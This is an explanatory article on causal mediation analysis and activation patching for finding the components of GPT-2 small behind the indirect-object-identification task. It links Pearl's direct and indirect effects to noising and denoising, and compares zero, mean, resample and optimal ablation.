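# Causal mediation and activation patching for locating critical components and connections in language models

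## Components, connections and paired prompts

Causal mediation analysis and activation patching are methods for finding which internal parts of a language model produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the model on a prompt, overwrites the output of one internal part during the run, and measures how much the model's answer changes. Repeating this for many parts shows where the behaviour arises. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a model computes its output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) give the usual motive in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which is that understanding the mechanism helps people predict what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs and find and fix its errors.

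### From text to next-token scores

A language model takes a text and scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Nearly all current language models are transformers. The examples here use GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by current standards, but researchers have studied circuits in it more often than in any other model.

GPT-2 small turns each token of the prompt into a vector of 768 numbers (the embedding), which encodes the token and its position. Twelve layers then modify these vectors one after another. The model then multiplies the final vector at the last position by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

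Each layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, in steps set out by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. At every position, a head multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones by taking dot products and dividing them by the square root of the key's dimension. A softmax turns the results into weights that sum to 1. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values and multiplies it by a fourth matrix. If a head at the end of the sentence puts a weight of 0.9 on the position of "Mary", its output at the end of the sentence is mostly a transformed copy of the vector at "Mary".

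An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLP layers transform it and often retrieve facts. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer, so it has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers.

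### The residual stream and the graph

No component replaces the vector it receives. Each one computes an output and adds it to what was already there, so that at any position

vector after layer L = embedding + all head outputs up to layer L + all MLP outputs up to layer L.

This running sum is the residual stream. Suppose that, for one of its 768 numbers, the embedding contributes 2, head A adds 3, head B adds −1 and an MLP layer adds 0.5. A later component then receives 4.5. If head A adds only 1 on another prompt, replacing the 3 with that 1 changes the sum to 2.5. A researcher can feed the 2.5 to that later component alone and leave every other component with the original 4.5.

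Before a component uses the vector, the model rescales it (layer normalisation) by an amount that depends on the whole vector, so changing head A's contribution also slightly changes the weight of all the others. Barez and colleagues leave this out of their equations, on the grounds that for a fixed input the operation is close to multiplying everything by one number. A patching experiment does not need this approximation, because the model carries out the rescaling again.

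Because a component's input is a sum with one term for each earlier output, one can draw the model as a graph with an arrow from every component to every later one, however many layers lie between them. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out that the software never computes these long-range connections one by one and only keeps the running total. The graph is a second description of the same computation, which Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) call the "factorized" view in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. It lets an experimenter change what one component passes to another specific component.

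Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give GPT-2 small 32,491 connections. One can rebuild that number by treating the query, key and value of a head as three separate inputs:

- Each of these inputs has a connection from the embedding and from all 13 components of every earlier layer. Over 144 heads that makes 31,320.
- Each MLP layer receives the same, plus the twelve heads of its own layer: 1,014.
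- The final output receives the embedding and all 156 components: 157.

With a single input per head, the total would fall to 11,611. Conmy and colleagues refer to roughly 32,000 connections and give the exact count as 32,923 in their appendix. The extra 432 is exactly three per head, which would result from also counting the step from each query, key and value into its own head. The size of the graph therefore depends partly on how finely the researcher divides the model. Wang and colleagues divide it differently, treating the same head at different token positions as different nodes.

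### One sentence, two prompts

To locate a behaviour one first needs a behaviour narrow enough to measure. The standard case is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang and colleagues introduced. The model reads

"When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"

and should continue with "Mary". A simple rule solves the task: collect the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, with random names, places and objects that are each a single token, so that scoring an answer means looking at one position.

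How well GPT-2 small does this depends on what counts as success. It scored the right name above the repeated one in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' prompts, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, since many other words can follow "gave a drink to". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, let the model generate its most probable continuation and found it correct 92% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% from its own run. On the other tasks in the benchmark, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, GPT-2 small got at most 10% right. Researchers have little reason to look for the mechanism behind a task the model cannot do, which helps explain why so many papers in this literature use the John and Mary prompts.

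The second ingredient is a corrupted prompt, matched to the clean one but altered so that the behaviour disappears. Two versions are in common use:

- Hanna and colleagues change only the second "John": "When John and Mary went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". Neither earlier name now repeats, and the model finds "John" and "Mary" about equally probable.
- Wang and colleagues replace all the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".

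Both corrupted prompts keep the grammar of the original. When a researcher replaces an activation in the clean run with the matching one from the corrupted run, the replacement removes the information that differs between the prompts but preserves the general information that the sentence is about people and a gift.

The choice between the two versions affects which components appear to matter. A head in GPT-2 small can draw only on its own position and earlier ones, so in the "Sally" version every activation before the word "Sally" is identical in the two runs, and swapping any of them changes nothing. With three new names, the runs differ from the first name onward, and a component that only carries the identity of "Mary" can have a measurable effect. Mueller and colleagues write that the corrupted input largely defines the task.

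### Two ways to measure the change

The logit difference is the logit of the right token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. If "Mary" has a logit of 16.0 and "John" has a logit of 12.5, the difference is 3.5. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit, so "Mary" is e^3.5, or about 33, times as probable as "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which corresponds to a factor of about 35.

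KL divergence compares whole probability distributions. It is the sum, over all tokens, of each token's probability in the intact model times the natural logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the token's probability after the intervention. The sum is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The following invented figures, which group all tokens other than the two names into one, show how the measures can disagree.

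| | Intact model | Intervention A | Intervention B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Probability of "John" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| All other tokens | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Logit difference | 1.95 | 0 | 1.95 |
| KL divergence from intact model | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Intervention A removes the preference for "Mary" over "John", which changes both the logit difference and the KL divergence. Intervention B halves the probability of both names. This doesn't change the logit difference, because "Mary" is still seven times as probable as "John", but the KL divergence is larger than for A. The logit difference may therefore be enough for studying how the model picks between two names, but not for studying why it produces a name at all.

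Conmy and colleagues came to prefer KL divergence for automated searches. It doesn't require choosing a wrong answer to compare with the right one, and a search cannot inflate it by finding a subgraph that does the task better than the full model. Searches did inflate logit difference this way, and some of their subgraphs for the IOI task reached values above 15. On a task about completing Python documentation, however, the task's own metric worked better than KL divergence.

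### Critical parts, circuits and faithfulness

In all these experiments, a part is critical if removing it sharply lowers performance, and the critical parts together are the candidate circuit. Miller and colleagues add that deleting an unimportant part should leave performance intact. To define "sharply", researchers set a threshold, τ, and keep a connection only if removing it changes the metric by more than τ. Some components reduce the model's preference for the right answer, so removing them raises the logit difference. They are not critical in this sense, but an account of how the model arrives at its output has to include them, so Hanna and colleagues select connections by the absolute size of their effect.

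A circuit is a subgraph of the computational graph claimed to be responsible for a behaviour. The claim can be tested by running the subgraph on its own. Hanna and colleagues do this by giving the model the clean prompt and again computing each component's input as a sum over its incoming connections. Connections inside the circuit carry what the earlier component has just computed in this run, while connections outside it carry what that component computed on the corrupted prompt. A circuit with every connection therefore gives the model's ordinary output on the clean prompt, and a circuit with none gives its output on the corrupted prompt. Other researchers use averages or zeros instead of corrupted activations.

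Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit, run this way, reproduces the full model. In the normalised form that Mueller and colleagues use,

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (model score − fully ablated score),

where the fully ablated score is the metric with every component overwritten. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 that it matches the model on the chosen metric. Values above 1 are possible, for instance when the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer.

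The circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand had a logit difference of 3.10, which is 0.46 below the model's 3.56. Suppose that the fully ablated score is 0, meaning that the ablated model favours neither name. This is a natural assumption when the replacement activations come from sentences with other names in them. Faithfulness is then 3.10 / 3.56 = 0.87. If the ablated model still preferred the right name by 0.5, faithfulness would be (3.10 − 0.5) / (3.56 − 0.5) = 0.85. Conmy and colleagues rebuilt this circuit connection by connection and tested it on a single sentence template, where its logit difference was 3.24 and the model's was 4.11. If the fully ablated score is again 0, its faithfulness is 0.79.

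Papers differ on whether a higher faithfulness score is better. Wang and colleagues originally defined faithfulness as the gap between model and circuit, and *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) also treats it as a distance, with KL divergence as one option. A score of 0.1 is good under this convention but poor under the normalised one.

A high score also means little without the size of the circuit, since the entire model is a perfectly faithful circuit of itself. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the model's connections and at least 85% of its performance. Mueller and colleagues instead measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the graph to all of it, and plot the curve. The area under the curve (CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio) is higher for methods that find whatever helps the task. The area between the curve and 1 (CMD, the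 integrated circuit-model distance) increases with any departure from the model, so a circuit with a faithfulness of 1.2 raises the first score but counts as an error of 0.2 in the second. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition in locating circuits that adopted both measures.

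## The theory of direct and indirect effects

Whether a component counts as critical depends on how much the metric changes when a researcher overwrites the component's activation. Epidemiologists and statisticians had a theory for measuring such effects long before anyone applied it to language models. They wanted to know how much of a treatment's effect on an outcome occurs through a particular intermediate variable, called a mediator. In a language model, the prompt is the treatment, a component's activation is the mediator, and the metric is the outcome.

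Robins and Greenland laid the foundations in a 1992 article in *Epidemiology*. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, illustrate the idea with a trial of a programme that gets smokers to quit. If quitting lowers both blood pressure and the risk of a heart attack, one can ask what fraction of the reduction in risk is not due to the drop in blood pressure. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, adopted part of Robins and Greenland's scheme under new names and extended it to arbitrary sets of causal paths.

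### The drug, the headache and the aspirin

One of Pearl's examples is a drug that treats a disease but causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug can therefore affect recovery both directly and through aspirin.

Let x = 1 stand for treatment and x = 0 for no treatment. Z(x) is the amount of aspirin a patient takes under condition x, and Y(x, z) is the patient's outcome under condition x with an aspirin intake of z. Averaged over patients, the effects are:

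- total effect = Y(1, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0))
- controlled direct effect at intake z = Y(1, z) − Y(0, z)
- natural direct effect = Y(1, Z(0)) − Y(0, Z(0))
- natural indirect effect = Y(0, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0))

The total effect compares treatment with no treatment while patients take aspirin as they please, so it measures how much the drug helps under existing habits. The controlled direct effect makes the same comparison with everyone taking the same prescribed amount of aspirin. Doctors need it to decide whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment.

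For the natural direct effect, each patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would without it. A manufacturer needs to measure this effect to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches. The manufacturer can't use a controlled effect for this, because people also take aspirin for other reasons and in different amounts. For the natural indirect effect, patients go without the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken on it.

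Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If recovery counts as 1, and aspirin alone does nothing, the possible outcomes are:

| | No aspirin | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 0 | 0 |
| Drug | 0 | 1 |

The drug cures the patient, so its total effect is 1. The controlled direct effect is 1 with aspirin and 0 without it. The natural direct effect is 0 because this patient takes no aspirin when untreated, and the natural indirect effect is 0 because aspirin does nothing without the drug. The natural direct and indirect effects therefore sum to 0, although the total effect is 1.

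This cannot happen in a linear model, where the two natural effects always sum to the total effect. Pearl proved that, in nonlinear models as well, the total effect equals the natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change, from treatment to no treatment. If the patient above stops the drug but keeps taking aspirin, the outcome falls from 1 to 0, so the reverse direct effect is −1. The natural indirect effect is 0, so the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1.

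### Why holding variables fixed is not enough

An experimenter can isolate a direct effect by holding the mediator constant, which blocks the indirect route. An indirect effect cannot be isolated this way, because the direct route from the drug to the disease has no variable in between to hold constant. Holding the drug itself constant would also stop it from changing the patient's aspirin intake. According to Pearl, this difficulty led people to think that the concept of an indirect effect had no operational meaning, and he cites his own 2000 book for that view.

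His solution was to combine inputs from two conditions. The natural indirect effect uses the outcome for a patient who does not take the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. This keeps the drug's direct route inactive without fixing any variable along it. Activation patching has the same structure, since it runs the model on one prompt but replaces a single component's activation with the one it had on another prompt.

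### Testing the same patient twice

To calculate the natural indirect effect, one must know how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken on the drug. A doctor can find this out only by giving the patient the drug, and then the patient is no longer untreated. Robins and Greenland had already pointed out that randomisation does not help. Comparing two randomised groups shows the distribution of aspirin intake with and without the drug, but not how much each untreated person would have taken on the drug. One would have to test the same people under both conditions, which, as Pearl notes, is rarely feasible.

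This problem doesn't arise with a language model, because its weights stay the same between runs and one run doesn't affect the next. The same model can therefore be run under both conditions and under any mixture of them.

Running the model also removes the problem of unmeasured common causes. In a medical study, a patient's unmeasured general health might influence both aspirin intake and recovery. In a model, the prompt and the weights determine every activation, and the researcher can record all of them.

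### The cross-world objection

Y(1, Z(0)) is the outcome for a patient who takes the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have without the drug. Statisticians call it a "cross-world" quantity because it combines events from two incompatible situations. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, stress that neither experiments nor observation can provide information about its distribution without further assumptions.

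A trial that assigns both a drug and aspirin at random can't always determine the drug's natural direct effect. Suppose that all patients take aspirin when they are on the drug, and half of them take it even without the drug. The drug can cure half of the patients, but only in combination with aspirin, and nobody recovers in any other way. The natural direct effect is 0.5 if the curable patients are the ones who take aspirin even without the drug, and 0 if they are the other half. In either case, the trial would find that half of the patients assigned both the drug and aspirin recover, and nobody else does.

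Pearl closes the gap with an assumption. He supposes that a patient's response to a given combination of drug and aspirin is statistically independent of how much aspirin that patient would take in the other condition, if necessary after adjusting for measured characteristics. This holds, for example, if each variable is a function of its causes and some random noise, and the noise terms are independent of one another. In the simplest case, with treatment assigned at random, the natural direct effect is then

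Σ_z [E(Y | x = 1, z) − E(Y | x = 0, z)] × P(z | x = 0).

This is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each level of aspirin intake is without the drug. In the invented trial it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.25. The true value may still be 0 or 0.5, and the trial could not reveal the error.

Robins and Richardson objected in 2011 that no randomised experiment could test such an assumption, even in principle. Richardson and Rotnitzky describe making such assumptions as a departure from the slogan "no causation without manipulation". Robins's own models include only assumptions about one world at a time, and in the simple case they give bounds on the natural direct effect rather than a single value.

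Robins and Richardson also found a way to reconcile the two positions. They replace the treatment with two treatments, the first of which acts on the outcome without directly affecting the mediator, while the second acts on the outcome only through the mediator. In the aspirin example, these might be a version of the drug that doesn't cause headaches and the headache-causing ingredient on its own. If both can be made, researchers can run a trial that gives one without the other and check the formula's prediction. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops this idea into a theory of mediation that future trials can test and that doesn't use cross-world quantities.

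Most of the objection does not apply to a language model. Researchers can run the model on a clean prompt with one corrupted activation and measure the metric directly, so they don't have to assume independence to estimate it. The intervention is also well defined, since it overwrites the activation with specified numbers. In other settings, Richardson and Rotnitzky note, it is often unclear what intervening on a mediator would mean. Blood pressure is a plausible example, since there are many ways to lower it, with different side effects.

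A model cannot receive the clean and corrupted prompts at once, so a patch that mixes their activations may create an internal state that no prompt would produce. Later layers may then process this state in ways that play no role in ordinary use. The measured effect is exact for that intervention, but interpreting it as the component's contribution to normal behaviour requires further argument. This argument should be easier to make when the prompts are closely matched, because the mixed state then stays near states that do occur.

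### Effects along chosen paths

The definitions so far divide the routes from treatment to outcome into those that pass through the mediator and those that do not. Pearl generalised this to any selection of arrows in a causal graph. Each variable transmits the value it takes in the new condition along the selected arrows and its value from the reference condition along all others. The path-specific effect is the total effect in this modified model.

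Suppose that x influences z and w, that z influences w and y, and that w influences y. To isolate the path x → z → w → y, one calculates

- z from the new x
- w from the new z and the old x
- y from the old z and the new w.

The calculation of w uses the new value of z, while the calculation of y uses the old value. Setting z to a single value could not achieve this.

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows when experiments can determine such an effect. Its example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches do not. Someone who suspects that AZT and antibiotics interact badly might want to know how AZT would affect survival if the patient's antibiotic use stayed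 what it would have been without AZT.

No experiment can establish this in general, because AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. The direct route is supposed to stay open while the route through antibiotics is blocked, so the calculation needs the patient's pneumonia status with AZT for the first route and without AZT for the second. This problem does not arise for painkillers, because headache affects survival only through them and never has to take two values.

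In general, the effect cannot be determined from data, even under Pearl's assumption of independent noise terms, if there is a variable W such that an open path leads from the treatment to W, and both an open and a blocked path lead from W to the outcome. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (Ogburn and VanderWeele, 2014) gives the usual name for such a variable, the recanting witness, after a witness who gives one account on one path and takes it back on another.

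The residual stream guarantees a recanting witness for every component of a transformer (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*), because it continues past each one. Let r be the stream entering an attention layer. Changing the prompt changes r, and that change reaches the later layers both through a given head and around it, along the residual stream and through the layer's other heads. Isolating the effect through that one head requires r from the clean prompt for the head and r from the corrupted prompt for every path around it.

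In a study of people, this would make the effect impossible to determine. In a model, the researcher can supply both versions by denoising, which means writing the head's clean output into a run where the bypass carries corrupted activations. The researcher can therefore measure the effect of changing the head's output, but the size of that effect can depend on whether the bypass carries clean or corrupted activations.

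### One component, four runs

Take a single component and a pair of prompts, and let the metric be a logit difference. There are four ways to combine the component's activation with the rest of the model, and invented results for them might be:

| | Component clean | Component corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Rest clean | 4 | 3.5 |
| Rest corrupted | 2 | 0 |

"Rest" refers to the prompt in the run and everything that reaches later layers without passing through the component. Later components are not frozen, and compute their outputs afresh from whatever they receive. Write Y(rest, component) for the metric, with C for clean and K for corrupted. The top left and bottom right entries are ordinary runs on the two prompts, and the other two are patched runs:

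noising effect = Y(C, C) − Y(C, K) = 4 − 3.5 = 0.5

denoising effect = Y(K, C) − Y(K, K) = 2 − 0 = 2

Both effects compare the component's clean activation with its corrupted one, but the rest of the model is clean in the first line and corrupted in the second. The difference between them is

noising effect − denoising effect = Y(C, C) − Y(C, K) − Y(K, C) + Y(K, K) = 4 − 3.5 − 2 + 0 = −1.5.

This is the interaction between the component and its bypass. Moving the denoising effect to the other side gives

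noising effect = denoising effect + interaction, or 0.5 = 2 + (−1.5).

The equation holds for any four numbers, so it requires no assumption about the model. Whether the component counts as critical can depend on the choice of experiment. With a threshold of 1, a researcher who uses noising would discard this component, while one who uses denoising would keep it.

The numbers also don't determine what share of the total effect passes through the component. One can divide the total effect of 4 into a noising effect of 0.5 and a direct effect of 3.5, which is what changing everything except the component achieves, or into a denoising effect of 2 and a remainder of 2. The component's share is 12.5% in the first division and 50% in the second. Steen and Vansteelandt describe a three-way division, which they trace to VanderWeele, that keeps the interaction as a separate term: 2 + 3.5 − 1.5 = 4.

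A cap on the metric would produce these results. Suppose that the component adds 2 to the metric and the rest of the model adds 3.5, but a later step limits the total to 4. On the clean prompt, the sum of 5.5 is cut to 4. Corrupting the component lowers the sum to 3.5, so the metric falls by only 0.5. In the corrupted run, the sum is far enough below the cap that restoring the component adds the full 2. Without the cap, the metric on the clean prompt would be 5.5, both effects would be 2, and the interaction would be 0. The same four numbers could also come from a second component that partly compensates when the first is corrupted, and the four runs are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

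The interaction in Pearl's patient has the opposite sign. If aspirin stands for the component and the drug for the rest of the model, taking aspirin away from the treated patient lowers the outcome by 1, while giving it to the untreated patient changes nothing, so the interaction is +1. A component with this pattern contributes only when other parts of the model are in their clean state, so denoising that component alone would not reveal its contribution.

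Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the size of the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ (size of the change in the component's output) × (size of the change in the bypass) × (greatest curvature).

Curvature here means how far the metric departs from a linear function of the residual stream in the region between the four runs. If the metric is linear there, the interaction is zero however different the prompts are. If the prompts have nearly the same effect on the component and its bypass, the interaction is small unless the curvature is very large. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use this to explain why Vig and colleagues found the two effects to be about equal in their 2020 study of gender bias, where the prompts differed by a single pronoun.

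### Two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

Researchers use the name "natural indirect effect" for two of these quantities. Pearl defines it as the effect of changing only the mediator while the treatment stays at its reference value. If the corrupted prompt is the reference, this is the denoising effect. In a 2013 article, VanderWeele followed Robins and Greenland in calling that quantity the "pure indirect effect", and used "natural indirect effect" for the quantity that corresponds to noising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues adopt VanderWeele's convention because noising is more common in practice.

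| Quantity | Value in the example | Robins and Greenland | Pearl | Vaidyanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising effect | 2 | pure indirect effect | natural indirect effect | pure indirect effect |
| Noising effect | 0.5 | total indirect effect | minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change | natural indirect effect |
| Effect of changing everything except the component | 3.5 | pure direct effect | natural direct effect | pure direct effect |

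Pearl's term can also refer to noising if the clean prompt is the reference. His formula then gives 3.5 − 4 = −0.5, the noising effect with its sign reversed.

An author's name doesn't reliably indicate the convention either. VanderWeele's 2014 article with Ogburn defines the natural indirect effect in Pearl's way. Steen and Vansteelandt state that they follow Pearl's terminology, but their formula corresponds to noising. In the worked example, the "natural indirect effect" could be 2 or 0.5, and readers can tell which only by checking which prompt the model was running on when the researchers patched the component.

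## What a drop in performance after removal shows

Researchers who call a component critical because performance falls without it are reasoning like neuroscientists in lesion studies, who damage part of a nervous system and record which abilities disappear. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested this reasoning on a microprocessor, which engineers already understand completely.

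### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, in a simulation that reproduces each of its 3,510 transistors. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, which left it permanently switched on. If the chip then never drew a game's first frame, they counted that behaviour as lost.

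| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

Testing only Donkey Kong would identify well over 1,500 critical transistors. Testing all three games narrows the search to the 186 transistors that stop a single game. No transistor in the chip is there for a particular game, so Jonas and Kording call the apparent discovery of Donkey Kong transistors "grossly misleading". Transistors make up adders, registers and other general-purpose circuits, and a game fails when its start-up code needs a circuit that the lesion has broken. Testing a fourth game could therefore change which transistors look specific.

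Jonas and Kording partly attribute the problem to the behaviours, since starting a game involves many operations at once. They argue that the lesions could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. This is a reason to use narrow tasks such as IOI, although even there the model has to process grammar and recognise names before it can choose between them.

The lesions also had effects beyond removing transistors. A transistor stuck on passes current when it shouldn't, so some games may have failed because of the fault's side effects rather than the loss of a working transistor. Removing a component from a language model raises the same problem, because the researcher has to write some value in its place.

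### The head-removal studies of 2019

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig removed attention heads from two transformers by replacing the heads' outputs with zeros. One model translated English into French. The other was BERT, an early language model from Google, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

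The translation model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Michel and colleagues removed each of the 96 heads that process the English sentence, one at a time. Only 8 removals changed the score significantly, and 4 of those raised it. The largest drop was 0.53 points. At their significance level of 1%, about one of the 96 tests would be significant by chance.

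They then removed every head in a layer except the best one. For most layers, this hardly reduced performance, and in BERT it never lowered accuracy by as much as one percentage point. But doing this to the last of the layers that connect the French output to the English input lowered the translation model's score by 13.56 BLEU points. When they removed heads from across each model, starting with those they estimated to be least important, they could remove 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance dropped sharply.

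Michel and colleagues found that most heads were dispensable one at a time but not all together, so they call such a head "redundant given the rest of the model". A small drop in performance after removing a component doesn't show that the component does nothing, since another may do the same work.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed far more heads with a smaller loss in performance. They multiplied the output of each of 48 heads in an English–Russian translation model by an adjustable gate, then continued training with a penalty for every gate that stayed open. The model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model with 10 heads left on one dataset, and within 0.25 BLEU with 4 heads left on film and television subtitles.

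The heads removed last had recognisable roles. Some attended to the neighbouring word, some linked grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject, and one attended to the rarest words in the sentence. With 17 heads left, the model still had at least one head for each role that Voita and colleagues had identified.

The two studies measure different things. Voita and colleagues froze the translation model's decoder but kept training its encoder as they removed heads, so the remaining heads could take over some of the work. Their result shows how few heads a model can manage with after adjusting. Michel and colleagues changed no weights in these tests, so their figures show how much the existing model depended on each head, which is the question in circuit research.

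Later papers give reasons for the surplus of heads. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) describes a simplified model with H heads, trained on data with F hidden features. About H − F of the heads can be removed without much loss, leaving roughly one per feature. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites both 2019 studies as evidence of redundancy. It also cites newer findings that a head's effect can depend on the context.

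### What each kind of ablation deletes

Kinds of ablation differ in the value that the researcher writes in place of the component's output.

A component's output on a given prompt can be split into two parts:

output = average over the prompts + deviation on this prompt.

A hypothetical head outputs 12 along one direction of the residual stream when the answer is "Mary" and 8 when it is "John". If both answers are equally common, its average output is 10, so its output on a "Mary" prompt is the average plus a deviation of 2.

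| Ablation | Value written in | Effect on the average (10) | Effect on the deviation (+2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | deletes it | deletes it |
| Mean | 10 | keeps it | deletes it |
| Resample | 8 or 12, from a random prompt | keeps it | swaps in another prompt's deviation |
| Noise | 12 plus a random number | keeps it, but blurred | keeps it, but blurred |

Zero ablation is the easiest to run because it needs no other prompts. But zero has no special meaning inside a model. In the example, the later layers have only ever received 8 or 12 from this head, and 0 is far from both.

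Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts, so the result depends on the set. If the set contains only IOI prompts, the average still carries whatever they have in common, such as the information that the next word should be a name. An average over general text would lose most of that. Miller and colleagues see keeping this constant information as an advantage, because it lets researchers study one task without also removing general grammar processing. However, ablating a component that has the same output on every prompt in the set has no measurable effect, even if the task is impossible without that component.

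Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on one other prompt. When the researcher chooses that prompt to match the original, as with the corrupted IOI prompts, this is activation patching by noising. A resampled value is always one that the component produces on some prompt, whereas the average may be a value it never produces, like the 10 in the example.

Noise ablation adds random numbers to the component's output or to the token embeddings. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call noise on a component a partial ablation, because the altered output still depends on the prompt. Later layers can still use much of the original information if the noise is weak, while strong noise can push the model into states it never enters in normal use.

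The choice between replacing an activation with zero and replacing it with its mean can decide whether a part looks indispensable or irrelevant. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few individual activations in the residual stream of Meta's LLaMA2-7B are far larger than the rest. The largest averages about 2,557, while the median magnitude is 0.2. They overwrote up to four of these activations and measured perplexity, which is roughly the model's uncertainty about the next token, expressed as a number of equally likely options.

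| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Large activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Large activations set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |

The model needs these numbers to be large but hardly uses their variation from text to text. Sun and colleagues compare them to the constant term in a linear equation.

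Not every model depends this heavily on its large activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on more than a dozen models. Zeroing the large activations raised LLaMA-3.2-3B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.26 to 18,440.82, but raised Phi-4's only from 6.08 to 6.23. Setting them to their mean instead left both models' perplexity unchanged. Owen and colleagues found no clear sign that predicts which models will depend heavily on these activations.

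### From "performance fell" to "this part does the task"

A drop in performance shows that the model does worse with the replacement value than with the component's own output. Concluding that the component does the task requires two more assumptions, either of which can be false. The first is that the drop came from losing the component's information, and the second is that this information is specific to the task.

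Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of information, from spoofing, a side effect of the replacement. Suppose a head copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence, and a researcher overwrites its output with one from a prompt about Alice. The model loses the signal for "Mary", which is deletion. It also receives a signal for "Alice", which is spoofing and may raise the score of a name that doesn't occur in the sentence. If other heads still pass on "Mary", performance could fall because the two signals conflict, even if the model would have performed well without the head.

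To estimate how much spoofing matters, Li and Janson use optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to those of the full model, averaged over the prompts. They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. Let g(a) be the average loss when the constant a replaces the component's output on every prompt. Zero and mean ablation each use one particular a, so their loss can't be below the minimum of g. Resample ablation draws a at random, so its expected loss is an average of g(a) over many values, which can't be below the minimum either. All four methods remove all the information the component's output carries about the current prompt, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above the minimum to spoofing.

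The comparison covers the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. In the table, "matched prompt" means that the replacement comes from the same sentence with different names.

| Ablation | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with matched-prompt results |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
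| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |

By this measure, about 89% of the damage from zero ablation was unrelated to missing information. Zero ablation also ranked the components rather differently than matched prompts did, so scaling down all its results would not correct them.

Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may not remove spoofing entirely, because every possible value might convey something to the later layers. The chosen constant also need not be a value that the component would normally produce. If all prompts in a task had the same answer, the constant could supply that answer and make an important component look dispensable.

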